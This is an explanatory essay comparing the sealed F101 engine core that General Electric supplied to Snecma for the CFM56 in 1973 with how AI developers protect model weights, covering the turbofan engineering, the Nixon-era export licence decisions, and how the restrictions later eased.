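# Sealed military engine cores in civil jet engines as a model for protecting AI weights

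## Engine cores, model weights and what sealing is meant to protect

The CFM56 is an airliner jet engine that the American firm General Electric and the French firm Snecma (now Safran Aircraft Engines) developed together in the 1970s. It came to power much of the world's Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 fleet, and the partners had built more than 32,000 of the engines by mid-2018. Its core, the innermost section, came from the F101, which General Electric had designed for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber. The US government refused to let the core go to France in 1972. It agreed in 1973 on condition that the core went as a sealed core, finished hardware that Snecma could install and run but not open, study or make. Official papers called this a "black box".

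Companies that develop large AI models now face a similar problem. They make money by letting many customers use a model, but the model is largely a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it without the developer. In both industries, the question is whether a company can sell a product widely while keeping its sensitive part out of the buyer's reach.

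### The air's path through a turbofan

Most modern airliners use turbofan engines. *Turbofan Engine*, a teaching page from NASA's Glenn Research Center, describes a turbofan as a core engine with a fan added in front and an extra turbine behind. Air enters the inlet and passes through the fan, the large ring of blades visible at the front of the engine. Part of the air then flows around the core and leaves at the back only slightly faster than it came in. The rest enters the core, where the high-pressure compressor squeezes it, the combustor burns fuel in it, and the hot gas spins the high-pressure turbine, which drives the compressor. The gas then spins the low-pressure turbine and leaves through the nozzle. The low-pressure turbine drives the fan through a second shaft, which runs inside the core's hollow shaft.

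The fan saves fuel, for a reason that *Military Jet Engine Acquisition*, a 2002 study from the US research organisation RAND, explains with one equation:

Thrust = ṁ × (V_out − V_in)

ṁ is the mass of air moving through the engine each second, V_out is the speed of the air leaving it and V_in is the speed of the air entering it. Thrust is proportional to the speed added to the air, but the energy of the moving air is proportional to the square of its speed. From a standstill, moving twice as much air at half the speed gives the same thrust for half the energy, so airliner engines have very large fans. An engine that wide would cause heavy drag on a supersonic aircraft, and fighter engines typically send only 0.3 to 0.8 kilograms of air around the core for every kilogram through it. Much of the difference between the two kinds of engine is therefore outside the core, and manufacturers have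 used the same or similar cores in engines that otherwise have little in common.

### Why the core is the sensitive part

An engine gets more work out of its fuel when the gas entering the turbine is hotter, but the turbine blades can only withstand so much heat. Langston, in *A Singular Sensation* (2025), says the gas in modern high-performance jet engines can reach 3,000 °F (about 1,650 °C) or more, while the nickel-based alloys of the blades soften and melt between 2,200 and 2,500 °F (about 1,200 to 1,370 °C). The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through passages inside them and out through small holes, forming a protective film over the surface. A ceramic coating adds insulation. The blades also spin so fast that the load slowly and permanently stretches the metal. Heat worsens this stretching, which engineers call creep.

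Metal normally freezes as a mass of small crystals, and creep, cracks and corrosion tend to start at the boundaries between them. In the late 1960s Pratt & Whitney, General Electric's American rival, began a programme to cast each blade as one crystal with no boundaries. The molten alloy freezes upwards from a water-cooled plate, and a corkscrew passage at the bottom of the mould lets only the fastest-growing crystal into the blade. Langston says the company took about ten years to get from the concept to a production engine, which he considers quick because gas turbine advances of this size typically take thirty years or more. The blades lasted up to nine times as long as conventional castings under creep and thermal fatigue.

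This work makes a core expensive to design and build, even though it is often a fairly small part of the engine. An engine developed from scratch can cost billions of dollars, according to *Military Jet Engine Acquisition*, so manufacturers often build a derivative around a core they already have. The F101 became the parent of a family of engines in this way. GE Aerospace's data sheet, *F101 turbofan engines*, records 469 production engines for the B-1B bomber, the last in December 1987. General Electric based a fighter engine, the F110, on the F101, and it won a Pentagon contract in 1984. The F110 now powers American F-15s and F-16s as well as jets in 16 allied nations, according to *Rebirth of a Classic* (Delling, 2024), written for the company. A version without an afterburner powers the B-2 stealth bomber. The CFM56 is the civil branch of the family, and General Electric has since used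 civil technology in a military engine too, upgrading the F110 with cooling technology adapted from the LEAP, the airliner engine that succeeded the CFM56.

A foreign partner who learned to make the core of an airliner engine would therefore have learned something about fighters and bombers. Around 1990, when the United States was rethinking its Cold War export controls, the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Commercial Aircraft and Jet Engines* made this point about cooled turbines: the processes that cut an airliner's fuel consumption also give a military aircraft more thrust for its weight.

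### Object, information and know-how

"Technology" in these disputes covers at least three things that a company can hand over or keep back. The object is the engine itself. Information is whatever someone can write down about it, such as drawings, specifications, test results and manuals. Know-how is the ability to make the engine and its successors. It consists of design methods, test experience and manufacturing processes, and much of it exists only in the memory and habits of the people who do the work.

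Anyone with a finished single-crystal blade can find out that it is one crystal by etching it with acid, which brings out the grain of the metal. But the etch does not show how to keep heat flowing in one direction through the mould while the alloy freezes. A sketch of the mould would help a competitor, though presumably they would still know less than Pratt & Whitney's foundry had learned from a decade of trials.

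The National Academies subpanel based its advice on this distinction. It held that know-how is "not transferred with the export of the end product". A buyer can try to reverse engineer a finished product by measuring its parts and analysing its alloys, but the subpanel thought this unlikely to reveal the design, materials and manufacturing knowledge needed to make an acceptable duplicate. It considered the overlap between those fields the most important knowledge, because a manufacturing process may be only as good as the design work that sets its requirements. It therefore recommended that Washington stop controlling commercial aircraft and their engines on national security grounds and focus on the processes instead. It also thought that manufacturing data should be controlled, but not the descriptive information that an operator needs to fly safely.

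The subpanel was thinking mainly of customers who receive a finished engine and fly it. Snecma, by contrast, designed the fan and low-pressure turbine that had to match General Electric's core, so it needed to know a fair amount about how the core behaves. The subpanel itself observed that joint ventures between US and foreign firms were increasing the transfer of technology. The claim that know-how stays at home when the hardware is exported is therefore better supported for an airline than for an industrial partner.

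Governments enforce these boundaries through export licences, which give permission, often with conditions, to send controlled goods, data or services to a foreign party. Some conditions address the risk of third-country transfer, in which the approved recipient passes the goods or information on to another country. Engines are relatively easy to track after a sale because, the subpanel noted, manufacturers sell few of them and can do the heavy maintenance in Western facilities. Nobody can track a photocopied drawing or an engineer's memory in that way.

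### What model weights are

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a program with a fixed structure, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the program does with its input. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, and usually further training on more specialised material, the weights encode what the model can do, although even the people who trained it can learn little about its abilities by inspecting the numbers.

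Weights cost a great deal to produce but little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. These figures are for 2023 models and are a poor guide to today's prices, but the gap between them helps explain why developers recover the cost of training by selling access, for instance by subscription or by the token. Customers commonly use a hosted model, sending requests and receiving answers over the internet while the weights stay on computers the developer has chosen. Some developers publish their weights instead, after which, RAND notes, guarding any particular copy serves no purpose.

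An engine is clearly distinct from the information about it, since a drawing of a turbine produces no thrust. This distinction fits model weights badly, because a weights file is entirely information but is also the working product when run on the right hardware, and every copy is as good as the original. Know-how is still separate from the product in AI. It is called algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to build capable models.

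### Four tests for every case

Engines and models differ enough that a loose comparison could support almost any conclusion, so it helps to apply the same four tests to each arrangement. The first and simplest is what the buyer physically holds. An airline holds a complete engine, including the core, possibly for decades, while the customer of a hosted model holds only the answers. Other arrangements fall in between, such as encrypted weights on a machine the developer doesn't own.

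What the buyer can learn is a separate question from what the buyer possesses. The engine subpanel expected the owner of an engine to discover little about how to make one. Model weights may reveal more. RAND thought that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights, and its sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them. It also notes that outsiders without the weights can partly infer a model's design from its outputs and response times, though some training techniques leave no visible trace. A rival can also train its own model on those outputs, a method known as distillation.

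The third test is what a thief has once the seal fails. Someone who steals an engine has one engine and will soon need spare parts. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone who steals weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research, if he has the computers to do so. A stolen insight gives the thief part of the capacity to build models over several generations, but no working model. It is most useful to someone who already has the computing power, data and engineers to exploit it. A leak of weights may also be irreversible. By 2024, RAND could cite at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently.

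The remaining test is how long the secret keeps its value. The National Academies subpanel called aircraft technology "a perishable commodity", since know-how spreads through product sales, patents, publications and competitors' own research. Still, it loses its value more slowly than computing technology does. A new aircraft or engine typically took three and a half to four and a half years from the design go-ahead to the first delivery. The F110 was still in production forty years after its first contract, although Delling reports that 92 percent of its parts had gone through some design change by then. In AI, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who starts two years late needs an eighth of the computing to reach the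 same point. A technique loses its value when something better replaces it or another group finds it independently, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to take weeks for some techniques and years for others.

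## The refusal of 1972 and the approval of 1973

When General Electric asked to send the F101 core to France, much of the argument in Washington was about how many years of lead the core still gave the United States and how much an export would shorten that lead.

The venture had begun in April 1970. According to Kennedy's history for General Electric, *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (2019), three Snecma executives met three from General Electric in a Boston hotel bar and suggested that they jointly build an airliner engine with about 20,000 pounds of thrust. Snecma, which the French government owned, was eager to work with the hot section of the F101, the engine the US Air Force had chosen for the B-1 earlier that year. General Electric was attracted by an alliance with a highly motivated French government.

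The companies could not settle the matter between themselves, because in the 1970s an American firm needed government approval to share jet engine technology abroad, even technology it owned and meant only for civil use. Licences for joint development came from the State Department's Office of Munitions Control. The fullest account of how officials handled the French case is an interagency study they wrote in June 1976, when Pratt & Whitney wanted a licence for a similar venture with Rolls-Royce. The study survives in a White House file, *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement* (Connor, 1976), which bears the name of the aide who recorded the president's decision. The law let officials control such exports for reasons of world peace, security and foreign policy. Officials took this to include the country's commercial interests, and the courts had consistently declined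 to second-guess them. The government therefore had wide discretion to refuse a licence, or to attach conditions that had little to do with secrecy.

### From the design licence to the refusal

In 1971 the government approved a preliminary design study by the two companies. An approval of this type normally set a technological baseline, and the company could then export information up to that level without asking again. For the 1971 licence, officials set the baseline to exclude the B-1 core. According to the study in Connor's file, General Electric nevertheless discussed the venture with the French as if it included the higher levels of military technology. The partners were planning their engine around the B-1 core, which the government thought it had excluded. It is unclear whether General Electric misunderstood the licence or was taking a gamble.

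The company made the request explicit in 1972, when it applied to renew the licence. It asked to send the French hardware from the F101, along with data on how to assemble, dismantle and test it and on the tooling and instruments involved. Instructions for taking a core apart are particularly useful to someone who wants to measure its parts.

By 21 August, Aviation Week (1972) was reporting that the decision had reached presidential level in both countries. Nixon turned the application down in National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 189, one of a series in which the White House told departments what the president had decided.

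Published lists give different dates for NSDM 189. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) list gives 19 December 1972, while the Nixon Library's gives 19 September, which is almost certainly right. NSDM 188 is dated 30 August and NSDM 190 is dated 20 September, whereas a memorandum of 19 December would belong about ten places later, between NSDM 198 (18 November) and NSDM 199 (26 December). The numbers follow the dates only roughly, so the order alone isn't conclusive. But the library worked from the original documents, and the FAS list contains other errors, including an entry from the Nixon years dated October 1962. The September date also fits the report in Aviation Week, which would have appeared about a month before the decision.

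The study in Connor's file attributes the refusal to "strategic lead time", the period by which American military technology was ahead of everyone else's. Officials who used this idea wanted to preserve the lead over allies and neutral countries as well as adversaries. They reasoned that a high-performance engine typically took five to ten years to develop, so a foreign company could receive advanced know-how and show no benefit for five years or more. They therefore did not treat the absence of immediate damage as evidence that an export had been safe.

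Other members of the 1976 working group rejected the argument. They pointed out that no national policy defined strategic lead time as an objective, and thought that if the idea had any merit, it should apply only to potential adversaries. Nixon's policy at the time of the refusal was ambiguous. Three weeks earlier, in a memorandum on space cooperation, NSDM 187, he had called for the United States to keep its margin of advantage in technology that mattered to its security, but had also told officials to expect to give advantages as well as gain them.

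George Shultz, the Treasury Secretary, had a more concrete objection. In Kennedy's account, he said the licence would give a foreign government critical technology, paid for by the United States, years before the F101 could enter service on the B-1. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, the Defense Department also worried that the technology would fall into Russian hands. The 1976 study offers some support for this. It says that domestic communists were much less likely to obtain engine technology and pass it to the Soviet Union in Britain than they had been in France.

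The French president, Georges Pompidou, took the refusal badly enough to express his disappointment in person to William Rogers, the US Secretary of State.

### General Electric's compromise

In early 1973 General Electric unofficially submitted a revised plan to meet the government's objections. The new plan changed when the core would travel, what would travel with it and where the most revealing work would take place.

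| | Plan refused in 1972 | Compromise of 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Export of the core | 1973 | Late 1974 |
| What Snecma would receive | Hardware, with data on assembly, dismantling, testing, tooling and instruments | Finished cores made in the United States, as a "black box", without detailed design, development or production technology |
| Combining the core with the French parts | Assembly in France | General Electric in charge of integration |
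| Testing | France | Most sensitive tests in the United States |

Integration means making the separately designed parts work as one engine, and whoever does it learns how the core behaves at every power setting. Testing also exposes this behavior, because instruments inside a running core record pressures and temperatures that nobody can measure from outside the casing. General Electric kept both tasks, so it could give Snecma the results Snecma needed for its own parts and withhold much of the rest.

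The delay was a smaller concession than it looks, because the core would still leave the country three years earlier than Defense Department practice usually permitted. That implies a normal release date of about late 1977. The original plan was at least four years ahead of that date, so the compromise left most of the gap in place.

General Electric seems to have given up little that it wanted. In a July 1976 memorandum, also in Connor's file, Brent Scowcroft and William Seidman, two senior advisers to President Ford, wrote that the company had wanted investment capital and a secure position in the European market, had not expected important technology from Snecma, and was "privately pleased" that the government had kept Snecma out of the core. Snecma, a much smaller and less experienced company, had accepted the lesser role because it hoped to improve its international standing. The advisers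 wrote that the government had excluded Snecma from the core because it came from a Defense Department contract and because any exchange of core technology would have flowed only towards France.

The seal therefore served the seller's interests as well as the government's. A company with no commercial reason to keep its technology secret from its partner might have proposed looser restrictions, and would have had less reason to enforce the ones Washington imposed.

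### Three options for Nixon

The case returned to the president shortly before he was due to meet Pompidou at Reykjavik, in Iceland, on 31 May and 1 June 1973. Flanigan, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)*, offered him three choices:

1. Grant the licence as General Electric now requested it. This was the State Department's position.
2. Grant it on the same terms, subject to an agreement on the physical security of the engine technology.
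3. Make no decision for the summit, and tell the French that the United States was still completing its analysis. This was the Defense Department's position.

Flanigan added that if Nixon granted the licence in either form, the United States should also seek France's assurance that it would not press for European tariffs on American aircraft.

Flanigan gave no reasons for State's view. In the 1976 case the department wanted as few conditions as possible to help relations with NATO allies, and it probably had a similar concern in 1973. The French had told Washington that Pompidou took a personal interest in the engine and that they needed an answer for their own civil aviation planning.

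The Defense Department preferred denying the licence to delaying it, and wanted to go on pressing for an entirely American engine programme. It thought the compromise still lacked adequate physical safeguards and that a formal agreement between the two governments would reduce the risk further. It also wanted General Electric to pay more for the use of the core. Waiting until after the summit would have left all these possibilities open.

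The value of a refusal depended on whether anyone would pay for an all-American alternative. Flanigan estimated that developing the new engine would cost about $350 million and reported that neither General Electric nor Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to risk that much of its own money for such a slow return. Support in Congress for an all-American programme appeared too weak to supply the money. Both companies had also concluded that they needed foreign partners to keep access to foreign markets, and Flanigan thought that American participation would make an all-European engine consortium less likely. He conceded that the venture might cost the United States part of its traditional market and would make Snecma a stronger competitor in the long run.

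Flanigan's economic argument therefore depended on his assumption that, without the joint engine, there would probably be no new American engine at all. He did not claim that the joint engine was better than a successful American programme. Nobody could test the assumption. When the same question arose over Pratt & Whitney in 1976, Scowcroft and Seidman told Ford that some people expected the company to go ahead without a partner, and that no evidence or analysis existed to settle the matter. They also reported that a new engine by then cost around $1 billion to develop, which makes Flanigan's doubts about purely private funding look reasonable.

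Flanigan recommended the second option. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, agreed, as did Shultz and Roy Ash, the budget director. Shultz had voiced one of the objections of 1972, so his agreement is some evidence that the compromise had answered them. Flanigan also drew on the Defense Department's proposal. The department had presented the lack of an agreement between the governments as a weakness of the plan, and Flanigan made such an agreement a condition of approval. Nixon chose the second option.

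### What happened at Reykjavik

The surviving papers describe a slower process than the more dramatic version that is commonly told. Nixon and Pompidou's summit in Iceland in May 1973 probably set the deadline and provided the occasion for telling the French. FlightGlobal, by contrast, writes that the two presidents signed a historic agreement there, and Kennedy writes that Nixon granted the export licence at the summit.

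The published part of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the presidents' economic discussion on 31 May covers exchange rates, gold, farm products and possible Soviet membership of the International Monetary Fund, but not the engine. Near the end of the discussion, Kissinger said that they would take up a number of bilateral issues the next morning. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the closing session on 1 June does not mention the engine either. Pompidou told that session that the two sides "did not try to decide anything", although they had exchanged details on several bilateral matters. He had just spent an hour and a half in private with Nixon and Kissinger. If the presidents discussed the engine at Reykjavik, they most likely did so in that private meeting.

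Nixon and Pompidou probably did discuss the decision. On 23 June an American newspaper carried a New York Times Service report from Paris, *GE Gets OK To Build Jet Engines With French* (1973), which said that Nixon had told Pompidou of it at the summit. A General Electric spokesman confirmed that there had been a new ruling but said the company was still waiting for its export licence.

Both halves of that report can be true, because Nixon could promise Pompidou a favourable decision even though, under the option he had chosen, the licence depended on agreements that the governments still had to conclude. He issued the formal decision, NSDM 220, on 4 June, three days after the summit ended. General Electric received conditional approval on 26 September and final approval only after everyone had met the conditions.

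The summit still mattered because it set a date on which the French president, Pompidou, would expect an answer. According to Kennedy, Pompidou had insisted on putting the licence on the agenda. Without that date, the Defense Department's request for more time would have been much easier to grant. Kennedy also quotes a White House consultant who recalled that Nixon "couldn't have cared less about this". If so, Nixon may have mainly wanted Pompidou's goodwill, which would explain why the meeting helped even though nobody signed a licence there.

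### The conditions of the licence

In NSDM 220, Nixon approved the licence subject to two things: an agreement with France on the physical security and protection of the technology, and an understanding that France would not seek new tariffs on American aircraft entering the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. By the time officials drew up the licence they had a longer list. The 1976 study in Connor's file records four conditions:

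- The United States and France had to reach a satisfactory security agreement to protect non-production information about the core.
- The French government would neither seek new tariffs on American aircraft imports into the European Community nor support others in seeking them.
- General Electric would pay the US government for using publicly funded technology in a commercial venture.
- An agreement between the governments would protect the licensed information about the core against third-country transfer, with prior American approval required in each case.

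The first and last conditions show that some information about the core was going to France. The licence excluded production information, so the agreements had to protect only the more general knowledge that a partner needed. Neither the seal on the hardware nor the rules on information would have been enough alone. Snecma could have passed on a performance chart without opening the core, and a confidentiality agreement would not have stopped its engineers from learning by dismantling an unsealed one.

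American officials required every technical assistance agreement to limit transfers to third countries and, at a minimum, to bar transfers to communist countries. In this case they also wanted a commitment from the French state, which owned Snecma and could influence what the company did with the information. The next section covers how the partners handled the core once it reached France.

The tariff condition served American trade interests rather than secrecy. France had been pressing for higher European tariffs on American aircraft and engines, and the United States used the licence to obtain a promise that France would stop. The promise bound only France, so another member of the Community could still propose a tariff, though without French support.

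### Paying for the core

The payment condition was an example of recoupment, in which a company pays a government to use publicly funded technology in a commercial product. Flanigan estimated that the United States had invested about $100 million in the part of the B-1 core that the new engine would use. His memorandum contains several ideas about how much of this the government should get back.

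| Basis for payment | Expected total | How it would be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Existing B-1 contract | $45–50 million | Charge on foreign commercial sales |
| Wider calculation | $75–80 million | Foreign and domestic sales both counted |
| General Electric's offer | About $80 million | $20,000 per engine |
| Defense Department's proposal | About $100 million | $50 million before any sales, then $50 million in royalties |

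The case for asking General Electric to pay more than its contract required was that the government was releasing the core unusually early, but officials had little means of insisting. Flanigan explained that the law at the time did not let them explicitly refuse a licence on the grounds that the recoupment was too low. They could make approval conditional on a satisfactory contract, but the company already had a valid contract for this engine, so they could not compel it to pay more. Its offer was therefore a concession, made while it badly wanted a favourable decision, and it matched the upper end of the wider calculation.

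This legal position may explain an oddity in the 1976 study. The study lists recoupment among the conditions of the licence, but elsewhere describes it as secured through a contract between General Electric and the Defense Department rather than as a licence condition. The list may combine everything the company had to settle before final approval. The contract covered domestic as well as foreign sales, as the wider calculation had.

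General Electric's figures imply a sales forecast:

$80,000,000 ÷ $20,000 per engine = 4,000 engines

At the same rate, the company would have had to sell 5,000 engines to pay the $100 million that the Defense Department wanted. The more important difference was who carried the risk. The department's proposal would have given the government $50 million even if the engine never sold, while General Electric's would have paid it only when customers bought engines. There was a real chance that they wouldn't. The partners set up their joint company, CFM International, in 1974, and by Kennedy's account it took another five years to win its first application for the engine.

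The engine then sold far better than anyone had assumed. The usual count is 32,645 CFM56s built by June 2018, about eight times the number implied by the 1973 estimate. A royalty of $20,000 on every one of them would have come to:

32,645 × $20,000 = $652,900,000

This is more than six times the original public investment in the relevant core technology, without adjusting for inflation. The government did not collect that much. Kennedy describes the royalty as a promise to pay $20,000 for each engine sold "for several years", and most of the engines were presumably sold after it ended. The Treasury's receipts depended on how many engines were sold before the royalty expired, so the government bore the risk of a slow start and had little share in the later success. Kennedy also reports General Electric's argument that spreading the cost of the core over military and commercial programmes would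 save the government $180 million over the life of the programme. General Electric was seeking a licence when it gave that figure, and Kennedy does not break it down.

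## How the core was kept closed, and how the partnership developed

In the early years of the CFM56, the core was kept closed partly by locked doors. General Electric built the core in the United States and shipped it to Snecma's plant in France, where it went into a room that even Snecma's president could not enter. General Electric's employees mounted the French front and rear sections on the core in that room, and the joined engine then came out for finishing.

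Some of these details are better supported than others. The official 1976 interagency study in Connor's file confirms that the plan was for General Electric to make the cores in the United States and supply them as a "black box". Flanigan reported that the company would take charge of integration, so it makes sense that its own people did the joining. Accounts of the room usually trace back to a single report by Flora Lewis in the New York Times in March 1975. She wrote while the procedure was in use, so she is a better witness than someone looking back decades later, but the detail about the president seems to rest on her report alone. An anonymous contributor to a pilots' internet forum recalls that Snecma's engineers could not look inside the core for many months of development. This supports the rule but doesn't confirm the room, and nobody can check who wrote it.

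*CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, a 1976 paper by the project's engineers on how the two companies managed the joint development, treats security as one part of the job, alongside dividing responsibilities and controlling interfaces. By then four engines were on test, two in the United States and two in France, so Snecma was running complete engines whose cores it could not open.

The dates of the first engine tests fit the 1973 compromise, which had delayed export of the core until late 1974. The first engine ran at General Electric's plant in Evendale, Ohio, on 20 June 1974. A second ran in October, then again in France on 13 December. The first core to run in France thus seems to have arrived inside a complete engine. If so, the partners needed the locked room only for engines they later assembled in France.

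### Where the engine comes apart

The procedure was practical because no gears connect a turbofan's fan shaft to its core shaft, and only hot gas carries power from the core to the low-pressure turbine. A manufacturer can therefore treat the core as a unit that takes in air and fuel and gives out hot gas, and another company can design the parts on either side of it.

*Success Built On Commitment* (1996), a statement by the partners' joint company, CFM International, describes how they divide the work. General Electric makes the core and the main fuel control, and ensures that the whole design works together. Snecma makes the fan, the low-pressure turbine, the accessory gearbox and the booster, a small compressor that squeezes the air before it reaches the core. Snecma also designs how the engine is installed on the aircraft. A French presentation by CFM International adds that each partner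 designs, certifies and produces its own modules and writes their maintenance documents. Snecma therefore could take an engine through certification without having to prove, or even explain, how the core met the safety rules.

The partners still had to agree on everything that crossed the boundaries between the modules. For a two-shaft engine split in this way, that includes at least the following:

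| Boundary | What crosses it | What Snecma had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the core | Air from the fan and booster | How much air the core takes in at each speed, and how uneven a flow it tolerates |
| Back of the core | Hot gas | The gas's pressure, temperature and rate of flow at each power setting |
| Hollow centre of the core | The shaft from the low-pressure turbine to the fan | The space available, the heat around the shaft and the vibration it must survive |
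| Casings and mounts | Weight, thrust and vibration | The loads that each module passes to the next |
| Controls and gearbox | Fuel, electrical signals and mechanical power | How quickly the core speeds up and slows down, and how much power it can spare |

All of this describes the core from the outside. A turbine designer who knows the temperature and pressure of the arriving gas can do the job without knowing how General Electric's blades survive the hotter gas upstream. But the seal hid the core's performance much less well than its inner workings, because a competent engineer can estimate how efficient the core is and how hot it runs from the fuel flow, the shaft speeds and the conditions at either end. Snecma needed some of these figures for its design work and could have measured others on its own test stands.

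A rival can use performance figures as a target, but they are a small part of what it needs to match an engine. According to *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France* (Lasserre 2005), a history of French engines by former officials and Snecma staff, engineers long found it hard to design engine parts by calculation alone. They relied heavily on experience, and each manufacturer advanced in small steps from its previous hardware. Snecma could learn from a test run that a certain turbine temperature was possible and still lack the series of failed and improved blades that had led to it.

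The division of work between the partners could also change. They first gave the gearbox to Snecma, then moved it to General Electric, which could assemble it more efficiently with its own parts, although by 1996 CFM International was listing it as Snecma's again. Work can move between partners like this for ordinary industrial reasons, and a government whose security restrictions depend on who handles particular modules would need to keep track of such changes.

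Keeping the core sealed would have been harder after a breakdown than during routine assembly. The 1976 study predicted that Pratt & Whitney would use its expertise to help any partner in its planned venture that ran into serious trouble, regardless of the licence terms. General Electric must have been tempted to do the same. If a French turbine blade cracked, for example, the cause might be the gas coming out of the core, and someone would have to tell Snecma enough about that gas to fix the blade.

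The main protection against such slips was probably General Electric's own interest in preventing them. No government can monitor every conversation between two engineering teams, but the company had been privately pleased that Snecma was excluded from the core, and an engineer who explained too much to a French colleague would have given away the company's advantage. The licence also let General Electric's managers refuse Snecma's questions politely, since they could blame Washington.

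### How the restrictions eased

It is unclear when the strict procedure ended. The ban on Snecma's participation in the core was still in force in July 1976. Scowcroft and Seidman thought it "not unlikely" that France would ask for looser terms if Washington let Rolls-Royce work on the core of Pratt & Whitney's engine. They did not want to agree, but warned that whether they could resist would depend on how hard the French pushed and whether a technical compromise was available. Others in the government had sounded out General Electric and French officials and did not expect France to make such a request.

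According to the 1976 study, the State Department's munitions controls applied to commercial engines only during joint development, when technology was passing between the companies. Once aviation regulators had certified an engine for service, the Commerce Department controlled its sale under a different law. The CFM56 entered airline service in April 1982, so it must have been certified by then, and the locked room most likely went out of use between 1976 and 1982. There may never have been a formal decision to open it, because a rule meant for a secret development engine would have made little sense for one that any approved airline could buy.

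Once airlines owned the engines, somebody had to open the cores to replace worn high-pressure turbine blades, which meant taking apart the section that Snecma's president reportedly could not visit. The French state also became an owner. In 1978 it announced that it would put CFM56s on its 11 KC-135 tankers, so the government that Washington had been so careful about in 1973 would own, operate and maintain engines with the core inside.

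Independent repair shops now overhaul the engines under licence from CFM International. In 2018 the company committed to stop using its licences to limit the shops to engines containing only original parts and approved repairs. CFM International (2018) also agreed to state in future contracts that the mere presence of other manufacturers' parts does not void its warranties. The version of these commitments published by IATA, the airlines' trade association, includes a promise to stop charging overhaul shops for access to the engine shop manual. In 1972, Nixon had refused to let General Electric send France data that included instructions for taking the core apart.

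The commitments also imply that other companies can make acceptable parts for these engines. They do not identify the parts, and a bracket is much easier to copy than a cooled turbine blade, but they suggest that reverse engineering can succeed for a single component when the copier has unlimited access to examples. However, making one part to fit an existing engine requires far less knowledge than designing the next core.

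### What became of the core

The core nearly failed to reach any customers. In 1977, the year the CFM56 first flew, President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber. According to GE Aerospace's *How legendary astronaut Neil Armstrong helped launch the CFM engine*, this worried some of the company's leaders because the CFM56's core came from the bomber's engine. By early 1979 the partners had gone five years without an order and, according to the company history *Extraordinary Together* (Stowe, 2024), were two weeks from suspending the programme. Then United Airlines, Delta Air Lines and the cargo carrier Flying Tiger chose the CFM56 to replace the engines on 110 four-engine DC-8 airliners. The 440 engines, not counting spares, were about a ninth of the 4,000 sales implied by General Electric's 1973 royalty offer, but they kept the programme going.

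The next large customer was the US Air Force. In 1980 it selected the engine, under the military name F108, for its own KC-135 tankers. The air force had more than 600 aircraft that it could convert, again with four engines each:

600 × 4 = 2,400 engines

The American government alone could in principle have bought more than half of the 4,000 engines. The new engines cut the tankers' fuel consumption by about a quarter. The air force had paid for the core as part of a bomber engine and was now buying back a version of it with a French fan in front and a French turbine behind. It therefore depended on Snecma for spare parts, much as Snecma depended on General Electric for cores, and neither side had much to gain from a quarrel over the 1973 terms.

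Boeing chose the CFM56 as the only engine for its 737-300 in 1981, and Airbus offered it on the A320 from 1984. According to Stowe, the partners had built almost 4,000 of the 737 version alone by 2000, when Boeing delivered the last 737 of that generation. The CFM56 family passed a billion flight hours in 2019. By 2024, more than 650 operators were using it on more than 14,650 aircraft.

President Reagan revived the bomber as the B-1B, which entered service in the mid-1980s, several years after Delta's first passenger flight with the CFM56. Shultz had warned in 1972 that France would get the technology before the B-1 did. He was right about the order, but mainly because of a cancellation he could not have predicted. The F110 fighter engine was also based on the core, so the core was becoming more important to the military in the same years that airlines began to own it. Releasing thousands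 of copies then would have been unwise if the secret had been the shape of the parts.

### Snecma's own cores

Snecma could build an engine core without learning how from the CFM56. The National Academies' *Competitive Assessment of Technology* credits it with designing and developing the Atar and the M53, which powered French Mirage fighters. It later developed the M88 for the Rafale, another French combat aircraft. But because General Electric kept its core closed, Snecma designed only the parts around it for airliners, a much larger market by volume, while still designing whole engines for military aircraft.

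By the mid-1990s Snecma's chairman, Bernard Dufour, wanted to change this. Moxon reports in *For Snecma's new chief Bernard Dufour* that Snecma had built an experimental core to prove new technology, and that Dufour hoped to use some of its features in a larger CFM engine for the Airbus A340. After 25 years with the same core, Dufour thought the partners should start on a new size of engine. "I certainly want part of the core, but I don't expect all of it," he said. Moxon writes in another article that Snecma planned to run the experimental core in early 1996, using its own money and funds from the French defence and transport ministries, and that the proposed engine could cost about $1.1 billion to develop.

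Dufour lasted only two years. Aviation Week's *SNECMA CHAIRMAN/CEO Bernard Dufour* says the French government dismissed him as part of a fierce controversy tied to increasingly tense relations with General Electric. FlightGlobal also gives the worsening relations as the main reason. Neither identifies the core as the cause of the tension, and Dufour had quarrelled with the French state over several other matters. But his request does show that Snecma still thought it had to ask for a share of the core.

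The core seems to have remained General Electric's responsibility. When the company and Snecma, now Safran Aircraft Engines, renewed their agreement in 2008, they kept the old division of work. The renewal covered engines of 18,000 to 50,000 pounds of thrust and ran to 2040. Snecma has still continued to use its own cores. In 2017 it was testing an experimental civil engine with unshrouded fan blades, built around the core of the M88, at Istres in southern France.

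### From a sealed core to separate ownership

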